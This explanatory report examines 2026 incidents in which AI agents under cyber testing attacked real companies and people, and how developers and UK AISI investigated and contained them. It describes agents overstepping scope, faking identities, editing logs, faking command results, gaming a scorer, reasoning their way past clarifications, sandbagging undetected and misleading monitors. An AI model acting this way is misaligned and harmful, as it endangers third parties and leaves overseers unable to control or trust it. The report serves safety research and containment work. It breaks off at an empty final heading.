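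UK AISI discovered the problem much faster than Anthropic had. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general network monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting outside their scope since 25 July. The institute acknowledges that a system designed to monitor the evaluation itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

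OpenAI announced its own incident on 21 July, before the out-of-scope actions began, but the public warnings about Mythos 5 came too late for this test. Anthropic had identified the malicious package by 24 July and published its findings on 30 July, two days after UK AISI stopped its runs.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic's October report

Meta and Google have also confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's the following month, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The problem was therefore not confined to one developer's models or one contractor's mistake.

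Anthropic described some less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During evaluations and the company's own work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

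In one of these cases, a model caused trouble without breaking into anything. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

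### How often does this happen?

UK AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but the two reviews measured such different things that the ratio means very little:

| | UK AISI | Anthropic's first review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an incident | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
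| Rate | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Internet access | Deliberately open | Considered possible in every run searched |
| What counted | Out-of-scope actions aimed at real people or organisations, including failed attempts | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems |
| How the testers searched | Automated scanning and expert manual analysis | A search by AI agents, with follow-up by staff |

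The difference in internet access could explain much of the gap. An agent without a connection can't attack anyone outside, so the most useful rate would count only runs that were online. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of Anthropic's runs were online, six incidents would be a rate of 0.6%. If only 100 were, the rate would be 6%, close to UK AISI's. Counting many offline runs in the total can therefore hide a high rate among the online ones.

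The tasks differed as well. A mistake in some of UK AISI's prompts led agents to believe they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. Three of Anthropic's four incidents also began after the model had lost its target or failed to get what it needed from it. If such dead ends were much more common in UK AISI's small set of runs than in Anthropic's large one, UK AISI would have seen more incidents even with identical models.

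UK AISI and Anthropic also defined incidents differently. UK AISI's most serious attempts failed, so many of its ten runs might not have qualified under Anthropic's stricter definition. Anthropic's total would probably have been higher if it had counted failed attempts and minor actions, as UK AISI did. Anthropic also searched each run less thoroughly, which is understandable because it had more than a thousand times as many to check.

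The fourth Anthropic incident doesn't change the rate to 7 in 141,006, because the January run was not in that set. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would be even less meaningful, because those transcripts include training records, logs from agents that handled only part of a task, and many tests unrelated to hacking.

Comparing models within UK AISI's test is safer, because they faced the same two ranges under similar conditions. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

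| Model | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

Mythos 5 looks worse than the others here, but its nine runs are weaker evidence than nine unconnected cases would be, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Even if all 122 runs had been independent, the overall rate of 8% would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The runs behind Anthropic's figure were not independent either, because four of the six involved the same fictional target and the same real company.

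The OpenAI incident gives no comparable rate, because METR and Redwood counted the 1,200 agents that had used the message board, not all the agents under test. About 58% of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. This shows how widely an attack can spread once agents share what they have found, but it is little evidence of how often an agent working alone would start one.

Even Anthropic's low rate would matter at the scale at which developers test. If one of Irregular's jobs involved 5,000 runs, each with an independent 1-in-23,500 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident would be about 19%. Over five such jobs, it would be about 65%.

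## Why did the models attack real systems?

An open internet connection let the models reach real organisations, but it does not explain why they attacked them. One explanation is that the testers were at fault, because they ordered the models to break into something and left them a route to the internet. The other is that the models were at fault, because they often had good evidence that their targets were real. Researchers call this second kind of failure misalignment, which means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intends.

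If bad information caused the attacks, better information should have stopped them, but if the models were misaligned, some would have carried on anyway. Researchers can check this after the fact by restarting a model from any point in the record of a run, changing what it has seen and watching what it does next.

### Why Anthropic changed its view

On 30 July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it had decent reasons. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and they didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a convincing company website doesn't prove that a target is real. None of the models pursued any goal except capturing the flag. The newest, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was a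 real company.

One detail did not fit this account well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine authorities vouching for its connections, and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

On 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been misaligned. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now saw both biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

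### Ways to investigate a finished run

Anthropic's conclusions come from several methods, each with its own weakness:

| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | Compared the model's stated reasons with its actions | Models don't write down everything that influences them |
| Showing evidence out of context | Gave fresh copies of the model single tool outputs and asked whether each came from a real system | The fresh copies lack background that might justify a different reading |
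| Questioning | Paused a run and asked the model about its situation | Answers change with the wording of the question |
| Resampling | Restarted a run many times from a chosen point, with edited evidence | The record already contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more |
| Examining internal activity | Used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words | The tools can make things up |

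Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both rely on the model's account of itself, which is in doubt here. Resampling avoids this problem and is the most direct way to test whether a particular piece of information would have changed what the model did. AI graders classified most of the results, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

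### Mythos 5 changed its words more than its actions

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. During the original run, the model clearly interpreted what it saw as a real system in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

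The testers' setup could explain part of this gap, because the prompt told the original model that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies did not see that prompt. The change in the model's answers during the run is much harder to explain. Shortly after Mythos 5 chose its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, while signs that the internet was real kept accumulating.

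The resampling experiments tested whether clearer evidence that the target was real would have stopped the model. Researchers added such evidence and restarted the model at action 67, just before it committed to the plan. The share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same share as before, and in one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

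The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 never again uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. This is good evidence for the setup explanation, because the model stopped attacking the real target when it had accurate information. But an agent is rarely told that a server isn't part of an exercise, so one that needs to be told is not very safe.

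The timing of reminders also mattered. In another experiment, researchers reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the model had worked for one turn since the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and after three turns it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

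Mythos 5 also gave inconsistent answers when questioned. When it admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this difference small.

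None of this establishes that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied. The closest evidence comes from a tool that describes the model's internal activity. In 44 of 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the tool's output described something real. In other cases, the output described the model as building a justification for continuing. That may reveal a hidden motive, or it may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence and found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

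### Opus 4.7 and the research model

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company without convincing itself that the company was fake. When Anthropic asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It had assumed that a reachable company with the right name must be part of the exercise. When researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not allowed.

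More evidence that the company was real therefore made almost no difference, while evidence about permission made a great deal:

| What researchers added to the record | Any contact with the real site | Contact that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
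| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The test setup explains Opus 4.7's behaviour well, because one clear sentence about which systems it could attack would probably have protected the company. But the model was still careless, since it questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays of key moments.

The main reason for optimism in July was that the internal research model stopped by itself. Replays of its run from the point where it recognised a real company suggest that this was lucky, because it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

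This model had at least investigated whether the internet was real, but it weighed the evidence badly. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while a fresh copy of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence did. When researchers later asked the original model whether it had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time.

A working way to quit would have helped prevent the attacks. Researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also attacked real systems when it had an impossible task and no working way to quit, although its own mistake had made the task impossible.

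### UK AISI replays its own incident

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that UK AISI didn't yet know when its agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute spent the following months investigating this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), presents the results and focuses on the agent that had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

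In a long run, the agent's history becomes too long for the model to process, so the test software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary written just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator with no internet access then stood in for the outside world for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

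The original summary misleadingly described real people as "personas". The researchers corrected this wording in all their experiments, so the error can't explain what they found.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to describe an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25. These figures count preparing an attack as well as attempting one, so the model would not necessarily have reached the maintainer every time. But the clarifications alone clearly failed to stop it, as the misalignment explanation predicts.

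UK AISI's result looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain line kept Mythos 5 from following its original plan. A likely reason is that Anthropic put the line in the latest output the model had read, while UK AISI put its clarifications in a long summary of an attack already under way. The momentum effect would make UK AISI's clarifications much weaker. This is only a partial explanation, because the two experiments also involved different incidents.

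Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although using one is equally common among human programmers. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

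All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They acknowledge that they rely heavily on the model's own statements, which they can't verify.

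Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, gave answers that clearly conflicted with their actions.

Anthropic published its own analysis of the case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". This is harsher than Anthropic's verdict in September on its own four incidents, when it said that Claude had never tried to conceal what it did. In UK AISI's test, by contrast, the agent had edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

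### Do newer models behave better?

Replaying one incident shows little about how often a model would start such an attack, because the record already contains the attack. Both organisations therefore built new simulated exercises in which models began with no attack in the record.

In Anthropic's version, the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. UK AISI used 100 scenarios, each with a target described as in scope, and told the model about earlier failed attempts to solve it. The figures in the right-hand column count only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

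| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | UK AISI: attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

Mythos 5 did by far the worst in both tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were much better, but in Anthropic's test they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. So the results don't show steady progress from one generation to the next, and Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model.

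The ranking is more informative than the rates. In Anthropic's test, another AI simulated the outside world and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Opus 4.8's figure in UK AISI's test may be too low, because the model ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

Models can also make zero attacks for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, the main reason in its reasoning was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack. A model that refrains because an attack looks too difficult might attack once it becomes more capable or when the target is easier.

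These tests have two further problems, which bias the results in opposite directions. The first is that some models noticed they were in a simulation. In every run of Anthropic's test where a model did severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so it might have behaved better on the real internet. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of UK AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure especially hard to interpret.

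Second, a model may behave well because it realises its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of UK AISI's runs, while newer Claude models considered it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic, whose September assessment had attributed the newer models' better behaviour to changes in training.

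### Reward hacking and persistence

Much of a modern model's training consists of attempting tasks and receiving a score, which strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If a model can get a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by fooling the grading program, it may learn to do that instead, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking could explain why agents took such extreme measures to get a flag that had no value outside the test.

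The best evidence comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Training had encouraged persistence in the research model behind most of the activity. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor examined the agents' reasoning in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

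Greenblatt (2026) summarizes that investigation and traces the attack to an agent that decided it couldn't solve its ExploitGym task legitimately and set up the new message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without building an exploit. They could have just submitted the flag, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject obvious cheating, so they began working on how to deceive it.

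This grew into a collective research project lasting several days. Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. Agents also tried to tamper with logs. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those examined, contained faked command results, though the fakes the reviewers saw were trials and easy to notice. The attack on Hugging Face came out of this project, which agents joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

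The agents were trying to satisfy a grading program, and they treated another company's servers as a possible source of information about that program. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this summer's incidents "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish literally, regardless of what the wisher meant. The Hugging Face case is arguably worse, because the agents didn't follow even their literal instructions.

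An experiment by Anthropic supports reward hacking as a cause. Researchers built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with easy exploits so that it would test willingness more than skill. Eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, never attacked. The researchers also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking. It attacked in 38% of runs, so the extra training very probably made the difference. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks, but not that OpenAI's model acquired the tendency in the same way.

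Mythos 5's history is less clear. Anthropic trained two versions of it. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that this practice made the model lazy, and staff found the other version much more usable, so that version became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. It later continued training from the same midpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

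Anthropic did not find a single root cause. If training had directly rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common over time, but mild forms fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. Another possibility is that the model learned to assume its surroundings were fake, which was correct in training but dangerous in a test with an unexpected internet connection. Many training tasks use mock websites, and in about 0.025% of episodes Mythos 5 reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless or dishonest behaviour as acceptable.

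### How much does the setup explain?

A sceptic could say that the agent attacked simply because the testers told it to attack, switched off the filters and gave it an internet connection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarised UK AISI's case as the institute having "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. In this description, the institute was the attacker and the models were its tools.

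UK AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and Cyber Daily reports that the lack of an apparent solution pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure: nobody was monitoring the models.

The experiments also support the sceptic on several points. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone when the operator prohibited access, and the research model gave up when it had a way to quit. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents, though they would also have blocked the legitimate exercises because they react to the instructions themselves.

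But the setup can't explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. Evaluation awareness may account for some of that gap, but that would still be a difference between the models. The setup also can't explain why Mythos 5 continued despite 16 clarifications that it could repeat correctly when asked.

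The models also didn't need an order to attack. Anthropic tested them on ordinary programming and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Such impossible tasks may be rare in normal use, but these had nothing to do with hacking, so the models that broke out can't be excused as just following instructions.

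The incidents surprised the people running the tests. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release checks, and had never tried a cyber exercise with mixed evidence about whether the systems were real and no solution in scope. UK AISI had also seen no clear need to forbid such behaviour in its instructions.

The dispute matters because the two explanations require different fixes. Sealing the sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's incidents without making the models better behaved. A model that uses its reasoning to justify an attack remains a problem wherever it has real access, and that reasoning can mislead monitors. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. Better training would not remove the need for containment. AISI (2026) says that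 test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### What independent reviewers have examined

The METR and Redwood review of the OpenAI incident is the only independent investigation of these cases published so far. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the reviewers took no payment from the company. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt lists what the review left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well the company investigated it. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the review doesn't cover the agents' earlier message boards.

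METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement, announced on 9 September, ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. UK AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

METR published a review of Anthropic in October, but on a different subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited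 rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR thinks the investigations should focus on what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. So far, the published evidence on how training shaped Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

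## How can a test be realistic without endangering outsiders?

Most of the conditions that made the 2026 tests dangerous were meant to make the results accurate. A real intruder has internet access, can take as long as necessary and has no list of forbidden targets, so a test without those conditions may make a model look weaker than it is. But some conditions improve accuracy much more than others, and a few can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

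### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers need to test a model both with its safeguards on and with them off. The first test measures the product that customers get, and the second measures what someone would have after getting past the safeguards, or after stealing the model's parameters and running it without them. Suppose two models look the same to customers because each completes 2% of attacks with safeguards on, but with safeguards off one completes 3% and the other 80%. If the safeguards failed, the weaker model would still be fairly harmless, but the stronger one would not.

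*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI when OpenAI's o1 was a leading model, argued that companies should report test results both with and without safeguards. It found that Alibaba had reported only basic tests with safeguards in place for Qwen-2.5, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. For an open-weight model like R1, results without safeguards are more useful because anyone can remove the safeguards.

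Even a test with the filters off can understate what a thief could do with the model, because a thief could also train away its refusals. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks those refusals, is more realistic, but it removes another restraint on the agent.

Protecting outsiders then depends entirely on containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cyber tests are unusually likely to go wrong because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. A test can therefore give a partly trained model with no filters a task that encourages it to look for ways around barriers.

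Testers have kept this condition because no other test measures the same thing. To make it safer, they have added monitoring designed for tests. A public filter has to guard against attacks in general, but testers can configure a monitor for the scope of the exercise. The agent can then attack the practice server, and the run ends if it attacks anything else.

### What the open internet adds

With internet access, an agent can download tools, look up newly published flaws and research its target, as a human attacker would, but it can also reach systems outside the test. UK AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. At the time of its July incident, the institute already used finer network controls in all its evaluations except the range involved. It now requires a specific justification for internet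 access.

Anthropic also makes offline testing the default for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. If a test needs the internet, the company works with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An offline range probably loses little realism when the task is to take over a company's network. The model can search machines for passwords and move between them inside the range, and testers can install common tools and documentation beforehand.

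The loss is larger for skills that depend on fresh information. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one FrontierCyber challenge by finding a fix that developers had only just added to public source code. If the testers had supplied a copy of the code saved a day earlier, Sol could not have found the fix, and the test would not have measured an ability that matters a great deal in real attacks.

An agent's ability to deceive people is even harder to test offline. Another AI model can play an employee or a software maintainer, but it may be easier or harder to fool than a real person. The agent may also notice that the scenario is simulated, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in UK AISI's scenarios. Testing on volunteers who have agreed to be targets would be more realistic, but slow and expensive.

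Success in an offline test is better evidence than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves a model can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. An agent that takes over a sealed network has shown that it can do so without outside help, while one that fails might have succeeded with a tool downloaded from the internet. Testers could estimate how much internet access helps by running an older, less dangerous model with and without it, though newer models may make better use of it.

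A connection limited to a few approved services keeps some of the realism, but each service is another piece of software that could contain an unknown flaw. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that was supposed to give them only software packages.

### Lifelike targets and stated limits

A fictional company with a plausible name and website encourages a model to act as it would against a real one. But a plausible name may already belong to somebody, and one of Irregular's fictional targets shared its name with a real website. Testers could instead use web addresses permanently reserved for examples, which no company can own, although a model might recognise them and conclude that it was being tested.

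Models can often work out that they are in a test anyway. In April, the AI Security Institute described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A lifelike company name may therefore add little realism if the rest of the environment shows that it is a test.

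Leaving the scope unstated adds little to most measurements, though it also looks realistic because criminals have no such limits. An agent that has to leave outsiders alone can still use all its skills on the practice network. In Anthropic's replays, one instruction prohibiting access to the real company's website kept Opus 4.7 away from it every time.

Anthropic now asks testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open by mistake. If the prompt instead said "You do not have internet access," the open connection would make it false and give the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be simulated.

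A strict scope makes it harder to measure attacks through third parties. Intruders often enter a company through its suppliers, and if the agent may attack only the company, testers can't learn whether it would find such a route. They would have to build a fictional supplier into the range as well.

Instructions are also too unreliable to be the only barrier. In UK AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even when told not to. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

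### Hard tasks and long runs

Easy tasks no longer distinguish between the best models, so testers need hard ones. But an agent that can't find a legitimate solution is more likely to look elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's fuller account also discusses the problem of difficult tasks without a safe exit.

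Both Anthropic and UK AISI now want testers to check that tasks are solvable. This would have removed one cause of UK AISI's incident, which was a mistake in some of its prompts. But UK AISI found that agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The requirement also fits badly with some of the most informative recent tests. Nobody planted a way into Zero Energy, and Irregular doesn't know in advance how to solve the challenges in FrontierCyber. If testers used only tasks that someone had already solved, they could not learn whether a model can find a weakness that human experts have missed.

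Letting the agent quit is one way to make a task that may be unsolvable safer. In Anthropic's replays, its internal research model always gave up once it could end a broken task without penalty. But some agents give up too early, as Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym, and their scores then understate their ability. Testers could partly address this by reporting how often an agent quit as well as how often it succeeded.

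Long runs are much harder to give up, because a tight limit on computing power hides part of what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that the limit also affects how fast the best models appear to be improving. But a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to leave its scope. If the chance of an agent doing so were 1 in 1,000 per hour, a thousand two-hour runs would produce about 2 incidents, and a thousand 15-hour runs about 15. The real increase could be steeper, because a reminder about scope has less effect the longer a model has worked since reading it.

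Testers can more easily run a test fewer times than make each run shorter. The AI Security Institute has released a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the result is precise or stable enough. The institute presents it as a way to use computing power efficiently, but fewer runs also mean fewer chances for an incident.

### The reforms and their cost

All three testers paused some of their work after the summer's incidents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the British changes, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's position in mid-August.

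| Tester | What it paused | Kinds of measure it added | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Its highest-risk cyber tests | Tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, changes to test design | It could resume most evaluations by 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, its own cyber tests briefly, and some higher-risk training | Stronger isolation, live monitoring, rules for outside testers | Cyber tests were running again by 31 August, but internal evaluations lost live internet access in October |
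| OpenAI | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and two weeks of reward-based training | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, continuous security testing, offline environments | It restarted work case by case, with many Astra runs still paused on 18 August |

Developers try to avoid depending on a single barrier. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one barrier, the correct configuration of the test environment. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that an agent could not reach the internet by breaking through just one component. If two barriers each fail in one test out of 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one test out of 10,000. The failures are less independent with a capable agent, because the skill that gets it past one barrier may also get it past the next.

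OpenAI reports that better containment has been very expensive and has delayed its research. As of August, it still had its largest planned run of reward-based training on hold. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it, though this varies widely between types of work. At that rate, monitoring would add about $86 to GPT-6 Astra's typical $429 run on Zero Energy. The added cost is small for a single test but large across a company's entire training and evaluation programme.

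### Mistakes that remain

Testers increasingly use AI models to check whether their containment works. Anthropic asks outside testers to do this before the real test begins. The model under test looks for weaknesses in the sandbox and tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own environments and says the models found several kinds of weakness, including new routes to the internet.

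Such checks are valuable because the next model may be better at escaping than the people who built the sandbox are at securing it. But a failed escape attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. The model may have had too little time, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which OpenAI has found Astra can do without being detected.

These checks also can't correct a bad decision about what to allow. The AI Security Institute published a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March 2026, and on 7 July it described using leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, its agents began targeting real people. They did this without escaping, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

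Ordinary configuration errors persist too. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox, and none of the misconfigurations led to a break-in outside it. On the Zero Energy range, a misconfigured router let agents reach services that should have been protected. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so its runs on that range probably took place after UK AISI completed the first phase of its reforms.

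The router error affected only the simulated company, so it distorted the measurement but endangered nobody. But it was the same general type of mistake as the one behind Anthropic's incidents, in which a connection was open when the testers thought it was closed. Even careful testers will keep making such mistakes in complex networks, so they need to build ranges where a mistake spoils a result without exposing outsiders' systems.

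They also need to notice when something has gone wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies locked down their tests quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. The incidents support this concern. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and before the reforms it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after its tests finished.

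### Rules for contractors

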